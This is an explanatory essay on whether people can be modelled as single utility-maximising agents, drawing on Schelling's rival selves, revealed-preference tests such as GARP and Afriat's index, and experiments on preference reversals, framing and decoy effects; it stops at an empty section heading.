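# Why a human brain is not reliably one coherent agent, and what that means for modelling people as utility maximisers

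## What it means to treat a person as one agent

Economists and decision theorists usually model a person as a single agent, meaning a system whose behaviour an observer can usefully predict by treating it as acting on beliefs and goals. In the standard model, the goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number such that the person chooses the available option with the highest number. Much research on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want, models people the same way. People who use this model assume, but seldom state, that each brain contains exactly one agent.

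At eleven in the evening, a woman sets her alarm for six so that she can work for an hour before leaving for the office. At six she switches it off and sleeps until half past seven. She has learned nothing overnight; she already knew that the bed would be warm and that she would be tired. By eight she is cross with herself, and the next evening she puts the clock on the far side of the room. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, listed this among the tricks people play on themselves, and thought that people sometimes behave as if two selves were competing for control.

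The woman who plans to get up early and then stays in bed may be one agent who values both sleep and work, and whose preference shifts once she is under the blankets. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, described another common view, that the person who will not get up is her usual self with something missing, like an engine that has not warmed up. She may also be two agents, an evening planner and a morning sleeper, who have different goals and share a body. Schelling was wary of how readily everyone sides with the planner. He pointed out that he wrote only when he was awake, so the self that might prefer bed "goes unrepresented".

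### Preferences and utility

A preference compares two options. Roughly, someone prefers A to B when she takes A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B (*Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). A ≿ B means that she finds A at least as good as B. If A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not, she strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, she is indifferent.

A person's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options A and B, she finds A at least as good as B (A ≿ B) or B at least as good as A (B ≿ A). Incomplete preferences leave some pairs unranked, which is different from indifference. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one pays an extra dollar, while a person who cannot rank them may still be unable to when one pays a dollar more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a starker example of a pair that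 may be hard to rank, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Some of these gaps close when the person thinks harder or learns more, but others never do. Some theorists interpret the lasting gaps as a sign of a committee inside the person.

How strict a requirement completeness is depends on what a preference is. Under the "revealed preference" approach, popular among economists, preferences represent what a person chooses or is disposed to choose. The woman must do something when the alarm rings, so her preferences are automatically complete, and at six she prefers sleep. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. In that case she may judge that getting up is better even while her hand is moving towards the clock, so her choice alone does not determine what she prefers.

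Preferences are transitive if A ≿ B and B ≿ C imply A ≿ C. A utility function can represent a person's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if they are complete and transitive. The function gives higher numbers to options she prefers and equal numbers to options she ranks equally, but the sizes of the gaps between the numbers have no meaning. If she prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam, then the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent her preferences equally well.

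To measure distance, decision theorists use lotteries. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that pays out Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust *p* until she does not care which she gets. Suppose that happens at *p* = 3/4. Fix Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok gets 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. This weighted sum is the expected utility of the ticket. In general, for a lottery *L* that yields outcome *O*ₖ with probability *p*ₖ,

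EU(*L*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ · *u*(*O*ₖ).

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as it is with temperature scales. If she had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have been 4. For the same reason, the numbers cannot be compared between people. Two travellers can share every number above even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences over lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity requires that when B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, at the same odds, never reverses her ranking of them. For example, if she likes tea at least as well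 as coffee, she likes a coin toss between tea and water at least as well as a toss between coffee and water. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of death would be worth taking for $10. People would take such a risk by crossing a road to pick up a $10 note, though many of them say that no chance of winning $10 would justify any risk of death.

The theorem concerns only patterns of preference. It does not require anyone to compute a utility, or the preferences to belong to a particular kind of thing. A board of directors whose decisions met all four conditions would have a utility function in the same sense that a person would.

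Choices are coherent if a single utility function could have produced them. But a theorist can make almost any behaviour fit this definition by dividing outcomes finely enough. If "staying in bed, as judged at six" and "staying in bed, as judged the evening before" count as two outcomes with different utilities, the woman with the alarm has maximised utility throughout. The philosopher John Broome defends a careful version of this approach, in which the description of an option should reflect the context if the context really changes how she sees the option. But every distinction that an observer adds after the fact makes the function less useful for predicting what she will do the next morning. The claim that a person has one utility function therefore has content only if the observer fixes the descriptions of the outcomes in advance.

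### The money pump

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* gives the usual argument that preferences should meet these conditions. If a system's behaviour doesn't maximise some utility function, the system throws away resources or lets others exploit it. This is also the usual reason for modelling real systems as agents at all. The simplest illustration of the argument is the money pump.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first example of a money pump, from 1955. An academic can have a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B, and B to C, because each higher rank pays only slightly less. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay is too large to ignore. He holds contract A and pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for C. He then pays another $20 to swap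 C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same swaps again.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, the trick works only if money can be combined with the options to make new options, and if each preferred swap is still worth some further sum to the victim however much he has already paid. The victim must also never look ahead. Suppose the academic knows the whole sequence of offers. He can see that once he holds B he will pay to get back to A, so accepting B means ending up with A and less money. He prefers C to that, so he pays for the first swap and stops at C. Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats this version of the argument, but he constructs other sequences of offers which, he argues, work on people who do look ahead. He finds compelling pumps against violations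 of completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

The woman with the alarm can lose money without any such cycle. She might pay a neighbour a dollar at bedtime to knock at six, then pay him another dollar at six to go away. She sleeps until half past seven, which she could have done for free. Her payments are evidence against a single stable utility function, but poor evidence about what should replace it, because two separate people, one paying for the knock and the other for silence, would also give the neighbour two dollars, and nobody would call either of them irrational.

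### When something counts as an agent

Coherence is a demanding standard, and people talked usefully about each other's beliefs and wishes long before anyone had axioms for them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a looser test. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his method for doing this, which he called the intentional stance. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent, then work out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. We then predict that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs. Anything this strategy works on is an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

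By this test, the woman counts as one agent for most of the day. A colleague who assumes she wants to keep her job and knows when the office opens will predict where she is at nine better than a physiologist could. But the same colleague will wrongly predict what she does at six in the morning. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, uses a term from computer science and calls the human agent a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that hides the underlying details and works well until those details directly produce some of the behaviour.

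Dennett's recipe can be applied to part of a person as well as to a whole one. The evening planner believes that somebody will reach for the clock at six and wants that somebody out of bed, so the recipe predicts that she will move the clock, and she does. The recipe predicts much less about the sleeper, who wants warmth and makes no plans. Schelling reports a proposal by the philosopher Jon Elster that typically one self plans against the other, which attends only to the present episode. If Elster is right, the sleeper may be only a part, meaning a component with its own pull on behaviour, and not a subagent, which implies goals that the part itself pursues. How many agents to posit then depends on how much each additional one improves prediction.

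### From brains to agents

In everyday speech, "she" can refer to four different things. Her brain is an organ. Her body is the organism that the brain steers and acts through. The person is the bearer of a name, a history, rights and debts. The agent is whatever has the beliefs and goals that make her behaviour predictable. In ordinary life these four coincide, so nobody needs to distinguish them, but in principle they could be separated. Schelling imagined several extraterrestrials inhabiting one human body, one of them awake by day and another by night, each with access to only some of the memories, and all competing to extend their spans of control. In that case there would be one body, one brain and several agents, but it would be unclear how many persons there were.

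Let *f* map each human brain *b* to the agent *f*(*b*) that it houses. The standard model assumes that *f* assigns every brain exactly one agent with one utility function, that this agent stays the same over time, and that no two brains share an agent. This assumption can fail in four ways.

1. A brain may have no stable utility function. The woman's choices might shift with the wording of a question or with what else is on offer, so that no fixed set of numbers reproduces them.
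2. A brain may have several at once. Two systems in her head might value the same options differently at the same moment, and her behaviour would be whatever emerged from the contest between them.
3. A brain may have different ones over time. The evening planner and the morning sleeper would take turns, each of them coherent while in charge.
4. One agent may spread over several brains. A couple or a firm might be easier to predict as one thing than as its members. The philosopher Luke Roelofs, in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, defends an extreme version, a "seamless" collective whose members think only in terms of "we" and do not know which member they are.

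Changing wants are not enough to establish the third kind of failure. Everyone wants dinner more at seven in the evening than just after breakfast, but can still order it sensibly in the morning. Schelling illustrated the difference with a hotel room. A traveller who expects to want the late film may make sure his room has a television, which accommodates his later want. If he instead asks for a room without one so that he can't watch the film, he is working against his own later preference. Schelling would even have paid extra to have the set disconnected.

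If one brain contains more than one agent, comparing their utilities raises the same problem as comparing utilities between people. Schelling's hardest example was Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*, held down by his shipmates and begging them not to cauterise the stump of his leg. Schelling first thought it obvious whether an hour of extreme pain is worth the life it saves. He later concluded that, if he were the one being burned, he could no more settle the question for himself than he could settle it between two other people.

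### Why one agent per brain is the default

A body can rarely act on conflicting motives at the same time. The woman either goes to the desk or stays in bed. Whatever motives went into the decision, an onlooker sees a single stream of action, so it is natural to assume a single source. That assumption works most of the time, because cases like the late film with the television left in the room far outnumber cases like Ahab's.

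Responsibility is another reason to treat a person as one agent. If a woman switches off her alarm clock and arrives late for work, her employer will not accept that somebody else did it. Courts are stricter still. As Schelling described American law in 1982, a man could not legally bind the staff of a weight-loss farm to hold him if he later asked to leave, and he could not write a will that he was unable to change. A promise needed a second party, and a vow made only to oneself had no legal force, because the person who made it could always release himself. The exceptions were narrow and mostly indirect: proof of mental incompetence, compulsory delays such as those before some marriages, and enlistment, where the army had its own interest in holding the recruit to his word. Institutions therefore have good reason to deal with one person per body, but this is weak evidence about how many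 agents a brain contains, since a court would need somebody to hold to account in any case.

Decision theorists mostly assume without argument that a person is one agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory defines an agent as an entity, "usually an individual person", that is capable of deliberation and action. Schelling disputed the assumption. In a 1980 essay he observed that economics textbooks had long treated the owner of a business as a single person too, until theorists recognised that a board of directors might not decide as one person would. Theorists had only just begun to reconsider the family in the same way, and he thought they might reconsider the consumer next. Two years later he told an audience that the "ordinary human being is sometimes also not a single rational individual", and that for some decisions, some people are more like a small group.

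When pressed, Schelling claimed only that it is useful, for some purposes, to view people as if they were rival selves, though he wondered whether there was any reason to rule out that they literally are. He disagreed with other economists about whether anybody is in charge. In the ordinary case he accepted that there is a referee, a self that looks over all the passing moods and treats them evenhandedly. A brain with such a referee is one agent, however much its wants vary. In cases like the cigarette and the alarm clock, he could find no referee, only selves taking turns. Gordon Winston and Howard Margolis, who also modelled the consumer as divided, did find one. Schelling was not sure whether they had seen something different or had just chosen a different method.

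## How closely one utility function fits a person's choices

Economists can use a person's purchases alone to test whether one utility function describes that person. They record how much of each good the person bought on several occasions and at what prices, then check whether any single utility function could account for all the purchases. Because the outcomes are quantities of goods, an observer cannot make inconsistent choices look consistent by redescribing the outcomes afterwards.

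### The axiom and Afriat's theorem

Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 each and pears cost $2, and a man spends $10 on two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices have swapped, and he spends $10 on four apples and two pears. On Monday he could have bought Tuesday's basket for 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = $8 and had $2 left for more fruit. If he prefers more fruit to less, Monday's choice implies that he prefers Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday he could have bought Monday's basket for $8, so by the same reasoning Tuesday's choice implies the opposite. No utility function can fit both choices, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

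To state the rule in general, write *p*ᵢ for the prices on occasion *i*, *x*ᵢ for the basket the person bought then, and *p*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ for what basket *x*ⱼ would have cost at those prices. Basket *x*ᵢ is directly revealed preferred to *x*ⱼ if the person bought *x*ᵢ when *x*ⱼ cost no more, that is, if *p*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ ≤ *p*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ. It is revealed preferred to *x*ⱼ if a chain of such comparisons leads from *x*ᵢ to *x*ⱼ. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that

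if *x*ᵢ is revealed preferred to *x*ⱼ, then *p*ⱼ · *x*ᵢ ≥ *p*ⱼ · *x*ⱼ.

So a basket that ranks at least as high as *x*ⱼ must have cost at least as much as *x*ⱼ on the day the person bought *x*ⱼ. The fruit buyer breaks the axiom, because Monday's basket would have cost him $8 on the day he spent $10 on the other basket. The economist Hal Varian named the axiom in 1982. Sydney Afriat had introduced an equivalent condition in 1967 under the name "cyclical consistency", according to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024).

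Afriat's theorem concerns any finite list of budget choices. It states that a well-behaved utility function fits the whole list if and only if the list satisfies GARP. To fit, the function must give each chosen basket at least as high a number as every other basket the person could have afforded. "Well-behaved" means continuous, increasing in each good and concave, which roughly means that extra amounts add less and less. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give a third equivalent condition, which turns the search for a utility function into a set of inequalities. For each purchase, look for a utility level *U*ᵢ and a positive number *λ*ᵢ, which can be read as the value of an extra dollar, such that for every pair of purchases

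*U*ᵢ ≤ *U*ⱼ + *λ*ⱼ *p*ⱼ · (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ).

For the fruit buyer, the two inequalities are *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − 2*λ*₂ and *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − 2*λ*₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which no positive *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ satisfy.

GARP is weaker than the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It requires a complete and transitive ranking of baskets, but the ranking need not be sensible. Someone whose choices between gambles violate independence can still satisfy GARP.

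### Measuring the size of a violation

Purchase data very often fail the exact test, as the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) observes. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't distinguish a person who slips once from one who picks at random. Economists therefore usually report Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index.

To compute the index, we choose a number *e* between 0 and 1 and count *x*ᵢ as directly revealed preferred to *x*ⱼ only if *p*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ ≤ *e* *p*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ. With a lower *e*, fewer comparisons count. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. The fruit buyer turned down an $8 basket each time he spent $10. At any *e* above 0.8, each basket is still revealed strictly preferred to the other. At 0.8, both comparisons become ties (8 ≤ 8), which are consistent with his being indifferent between the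 baskets, so his index is 0.8.

This means that some utility function ranks each of his baskets at least as high as anything he could have bought for $8. He behaves like a maximiser who tolerates wasting up to a fifth of his money. This does not mean that 80% of his choices were consistent.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed a different measure, the money pump index. A trader could buy four apples and two pears at Monday's prices for $8 and sell them to the man on Tuesday for $10. The trader could also buy the other basket at Tuesday's prices for $8 and sell it to him at Monday's prices for $10. The trader's total profit is $4 and the man spends $20, so the index is 20%.

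Here the two measures agree, but they can differ in longer cycles. Within a cycle, Afriat's index depends only on the weakest comparison, while the money pump index adds up all of them. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which Afriat's index is 1 although the pump extracts almost everything the consumer spends. Two of the three comparisons are exact ties in cost. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns more generally that when a comparison rests on an exact tie, Afriat's index can equal 1 even though the axiom fails.

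### How people score

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known large experiment. The researchers recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants saw a randomly drawn budget line and divided points between a blue account and a red one. Each account was equally likely to be the one that paid out, at €0.25 a point. At the end, the computer picked one round to determine the participant's payment.

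The efficiency index averaged 0.881, which means the researchers had to shrink a person's budgets by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. Varian had suggested 0.95 as a threshold for being close enough to utility maximisation. Choi and colleagues report that 45.2% of participants scored above it, and that 22.8% had no violations at all. They also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659. For a typical participant, dropping two or three of the 25 decisions was enough to make the rest consistent.

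Younger, richer and more educated people scored higher, and men scored slightly higher than women. The oldest participants wasted about 5 percentage points more of their budgets than the youngest. Households had 15 to 19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher. Choi and colleagues compared households with similar income, education and family structure, and the relation held when they also controlled for risk tolerance and conscientiousness. They interpret the score as a measure of the ability to make good decisions. This correlation does not establish that inconsistency makes people poorer, but it makes it unlikely that the scores reflect only mouse errors.

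Children's choices are surprisingly consistent. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) gave schoolchildren and economics undergraduates 11 menus, each with three to seven combinations of potato chips and fruit juice. Participants circled their favourite combination on each menu, had two chances to change their minds, and took home their choice from one menu. A violation here is a choice that contradicts at least one of the person's other choices, so nobody could have more than 11.

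| Group | Number of people | Average violations | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders (about 7) | 31 | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders (about 11) | 42 | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates (about 21) | 55 | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choice | | 8.9 | 0.65 |

About a quarter of the seven-year-olds and 62% of the eleven-year-olds never broke the axiom. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only a quarter of seven-year-olds can choose rationally, because more people would fail a harder test. Earlier experiments on students support this. When James Andreoni and John Miller asked 142 students to divide money between themselves and another person, 9% broke the axiom. In a more demanding experiment by Reinhard Sippel with many consumer goods, 24 of 42 students (57%) broke it.

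Echenique, Lee and Shum studied two years of checkout records from 494 households in a Midwestern American city, grouping food purchases into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The violations were mostly small. A trader exploiting a typical violation as a money pump would have extracted about 6% of the household's food spending, or $12.80 a month.

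The recorded prices were shelf prices, but shoppers with coupons sometimes paid less. Echenique and colleagues found that price errors as large as these discounts could account for all of the violations. They acknowledge that their test rejects rationality too rarely, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5% of the violations were too big to explain. A household may also contain several people with different tastes, so economists have adapted these tests to couples.

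### Cycles or noise

The academic with three contracts contradicted himself even though no budgets were involved, because his preferences formed a cycle. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky reported such cycles among people choosing between simple money lotteries. His explanation was similar. People ignore the odds and take the bigger prize when two lotteries have nearly the same odds, but take the better odds when the difference is noticeable. They can therefore move in small steps towards bigger prizes and end up with a lottery they would swap for the one they started with.

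This is hard to test because people who face the same pair of lotteries several times do not always choose the same one. Tversky, as quoted by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, thought that this reflected "momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process". He therefore defined preference by how often a person chooses each option. Let *P*(A, B) be the probability that someone picks A over B. Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if *P*(A, B) ≥ ½ and *P*(B, C) ≥ ½, then *P*(A, C) ≥ ½.

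A person can violate this condition without having an intransitive preference. Suppose someone wakes up each morning with one of three rankings, each equally likely: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. Each ranking is transitive. But on average, the person prefers A to B on two mornings out of three, B to C on two out of three, and C to A on two out of three, so an experimenter who pools choices from many mornings would find a cycle.

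There is a better test for this possibility. Any strict ranking of three options agrees with either one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". It cannot agree with all three, or with none. If every momentary ranking is transitive, then however often the person switches between them,

1 ≤ *P*(A, B) + *P*(B, C) + *P*(C, A) ≤ 2.

In the example, the sum is exactly 2, so the choices pass. Someone who followed the cycle 90% of the time at each step would have a sum of 2.7 and fail.

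In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter and his co-authors reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was lacking. Their model allows a person's ranking of the options to vary from moment to moment as long as each ranking is transitive. They showed that it fits the data from many of the experiments designed to produce cycles.

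Attempts to replicate Tversky's result have had mixed success. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six repetitions of his lottery task and noted that the early ones agreed with him, while more recent work cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. *Risky decision making* lists several recent attempts that did not reproduce his pattern. The robust cycles that a money pump requires therefore seem to be rarer than Tversky's paper suggested.

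But this defence of transitivity does not restore the single utility function, because "noise" can mean two things. One is error around a fixed ranking, as when a person who always prefers A presses the wrong button. Choi and colleagues simulated people like this, who pick an allocation *x* with a probability proportional to e^(*γU*(*x*)). When *γ* is zero they choose at random, and as *γ* rises they make fewer mistakes, especially those that would lose a lot of utility. Each simulated person has one stable utility function and can still score below 1. The other kind of noise is a change in the ranking itself, which Regenwetter's model permits. A person whose ranking changes daily has transitive preferences each day, but no single utility function fits their choices over the whole week.

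The two kinds produce different patterns of choice. If a person has one strict ranking and picks the higher-ranked option from each pair more than half the time, the most frequent choices reproduce that ranking, so a real majority cycle cannot appear. In budget data, Echenique and colleagues show that a household that alternates between two utility functions can violate the axiom even when prices hardly move. They looked for this pattern in purchases of ice cream, which people buy more of in summer. Violations between summer and winter were no larger than those between winter and spring (1.52% against 2.16%). This is only weak evidence against a seasonal change in tastes, because shops tend to cut prices when demand for a product peaks, and those cuts could hide the change.

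### What a high score leaves open

Some consistency tests are so easy that even someone choosing at random would usually pass. The fruit buyer failed only because he bought mostly the more expensive fruit on both days. A buyer with no preferences, who picked a random point on each budget line, would contradict himself only if he landed in the third of Monday's line with the most pears and the third of Tuesday's line with the most apples. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so he would pass eight times out of nine. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by how often random choosers fail it. The Dutch experiment has the highest possible power by this measure, because every simulated random chooser had at least one violation.

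In the checkout records, 396 of the 494 households violated the axiom, but when Echenique, Lee and Shum gave the same budgets to random choosers, only three or four did. A likely explanation is Crawford and Tian's proof that, for a fixed number of purchases and under mild conditions on prices, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In their illustration with two budgets, the share rises from 82% with two goods to about 95% with three. A contradiction requires someone to concentrate spending on goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. Real shoppers have favourites to concentrate on, but a random division of money among many goods seldom favours any of them heavily. Random choice is therefore a poor stand-in for irrationality, as Echenique and colleagues also argue, since there are many ways to be irrational.

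People can also reach a high score by following a rule that has little to do with what they want. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry first tried their menus on economics graduate students and faculty. Most of them chose all chips or all juice, and explained afterwards that they knew this would keep their choices consistent. Avoiding an embarrassing violation mattered more to them than which snacks they got.

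In the Dutch experiment, a person who put every point in the blue account would score a perfect 1, even in rounds where the red account offered more points. Because the accounts had equal chances of paying out, 20 points in blue and 41 in red is the same gamble as 41 in blue and 20 in red. Choi and colleagues therefore added the mirror image of each decision to each person's record, which lowered the average score from 0.881 to 0.733.

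A person's consistency score in one task may also be of little use for predicting their score in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied customers of a chain with more than 400 supermarkets in southern China. They had two years of monthly records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases, and they persuaded 1,055 of these customers to make 22 decisions much like those in the Dutch experiment. Consistency in the experiment did not correlate with consistency in the supermarket on any of the four indices they used.

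The subject of the choices does not seem to be the main reason. Another 302 customers completed three experimental tasks, about risk, sharing money and food, and their scores on the three were moderately correlated. Chen and colleagues found that supermarket choices were more random, and that their consistency varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Practice, rules of thumb and cognitive ability mattered more in the experiments. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the Dutch scores measure one general ability, though the link between those scores and wealth suggests that they measure something that matters outside the laboratory.

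These tests can also miss changes in a person's preferences over time. Harbaugh's participants made their choices in about nine minutes. The woman with the alarm clock could pass a test that short at eleven in the evening and another at six in the morning, even though she wanted different things at the two times. Shopping records cover years, but the researchers add up purchases over a month or four weeks. If a man buys vegetables on Monday and crisps on Friday, and regrets the crisps every Saturday, his monthly totals may look like those of someone with steady, moderate tastes.

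The same problem arises between settings. Suppose the fruit buyer made Monday's purchase near his office and Tuesday's near his home. Each record satisfies GARP on its own, but the combined record has an index of 0.8. If he always acted on one set of preferences at work and another at home, the separate records would continue to satisfy GARP however long he shopped. Choi and colleagues express this by adding a variable *ω* to the utility function, giving *U*(*x*₁, *x*₂; *ω*). A person's choices satisfy GARP if *ω* stays fixed, but may violate it if *ω* changes between choices.

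Chen and colleagues could compare how consistent their customers' choices were in the two settings, but not whether the customers had the same preferences in both, because separate purchases of food and experimental tokens can't be used to work out how someone would rank a basket of pork and cabbage against a pile of tokens. To test whether *ω* matters, an experimenter has to offer the same outcomes twice and change only the wording, the other options or the state of the person choosing.

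## Preferences that change with the description, the options and the person's state

A choice depends on context if it changes even when the outcomes stay the same. An experimenter can produce these changes and predict their direction, unlike the random errors that lower people's scores on budget tests.

### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet was a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet was a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. If both answers came from a single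 utility function, each student would put the higher price on the bet he had picked.

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference every time they chose the safer bet, by asking a higher price for the riskier one. They reported feeling as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about their other choices.

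Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could produce this pattern. Suppose a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability *p* in both tasks, but gives the wrong answer at some fixed rate when choosing and at another fixed rate when pricing. If *a* and *b* are the proportions in the top row of the table and *c* and *d* those in the bottom row, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*).

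The table gives about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) can never exceed 0.25, so no error rates of this kind fit the data.

The students in that experiment only imagined the bets. Another 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and several chances to revise their answers. Six of them always reversed and five sometimes did. In an interview transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student three times chose a near-certain 400 points over a bet with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. Yet his final prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. A trader could sell him the riskier bet for 550, let him swap it for the safer one, buy that back for 400, and end up with both bets and 150 of his points. The experimenters interviewed 11 students and explained this money pump to those who would not revise their answers. Six changed an answer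 after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the pump, and two refused to change anything.

Economists were sceptical. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but preference reversals persisted under stronger incentives and stricter controls. Cox and Grether later made the reversals less common (Collins and James, 2015).

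Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, traced the discrepancy to the pricing task. They offered 184 people an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times, and repeatedly between each bet and various sums of cash. The sum at which someone switches from the bet to the cash shows what the bet is worth to her without her having to name a price. These inferred values contradicted the direct choices of only 13 people, 12 of them in the usual direction. When the same people then valued the bets directly by moving a slider, 117 reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. Eighty-five people typically valued the riskier bet at more than £12, although they had turned it down all eight times for a bet that paid at most £12.

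Noise could explain some of the older results. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that two measurements of the same stable preference can differ if one is noisier. If everyone slightly prefers the safer bet but prices bets sloppily, 90% of people might choose it while only 60% price it higher. O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined 323 earlier experiments and could reject stable preferences in only 20% of them, even under their strictest assumptions. Most of those experiments are therefore weaker evidence of instability than economists had thought.

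However, under their basic model, anyone who chooses the safer bet more than half the time must also price it higher more than half the time. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, 102 of the 117 people who reversed chose the safer bet on all eight occasions but typically priced it lower, which symmetric noise around one preference does not explain.

### Gains and losses

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group could accept 400 deaths for certain, or take a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although its outcome was the same as in the first group.

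Let *u*(*n*) be the utility of *n* survivors. Under both wordings, the certain programme is worth *u*(200) and the gamble is worth ⅓*u*(600) + ⅔*u*(0). A person may prefer either one, depending on how cautious they are, but has no reason to switch when the wording changes. Assuming the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched if they had seen the other wording.

One objection is that the wordings are not equivalent. "200 people will be saved" does not say what happens to the other 400, and a reader might suppose that some of them survive too. In a later experiment on 1,697 people matched to the US census, mismatched descriptions accounted for part of the effect, but 477 of the participants saw complete, matched descriptions and their choices still shifted with the wording. The framing effect has held up better than many famous findings in psychology.

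### An option nobody wants

Suppose a shopper is choosing between two toaster ovens. Oven A scores 7 for durability and 5 for ease of cleaning, and oven B scores 5 and 7. The shop then adds a third oven as a decoy, which scores 6 and 4, so it is worse than A on both counts but more durable than B. Marketing researchers have reported dozens of experiments in which a decoy like this made people more likely to choose the option it resembles, which here is oven A.

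This is a more serious failure than a ranking that varies from day to day. Suppose a shopper has a strict ranking each morning and buys the highest-ranked oven available. Whenever A ranks first among three ovens, it also ranks above B, so adding the third oven can lower A's share but cannot raise it. The changing rankings that Regenwetter and his co-authors used to explain apparent cycles therefore cannot explain a decoy that raises A's share.

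But the effect may be narrower than the number of experiments suggests. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it mostly when numbers described every attribute, as with the ovens. It did not typically appear when people tasted a drink, or when they chose between hotel rooms using numerical prices but judged quality from a photograph. Defenders replied that a decoy can work only on people who notice it is inferior and have no strong favourite already. Other experimenters reversed the effect just by rearranging the display. These results suggest that the effect depends on attributes being easy to compare, and they give little reason to expect it in most real shops.

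Biologists have reported decoy effects in honeybees and even in slime moulds, so a simple process of comparing options seems to be enough to produce them. A decoy effect is therefore weak evidence that a person has rival selves.

### Hot and cold states

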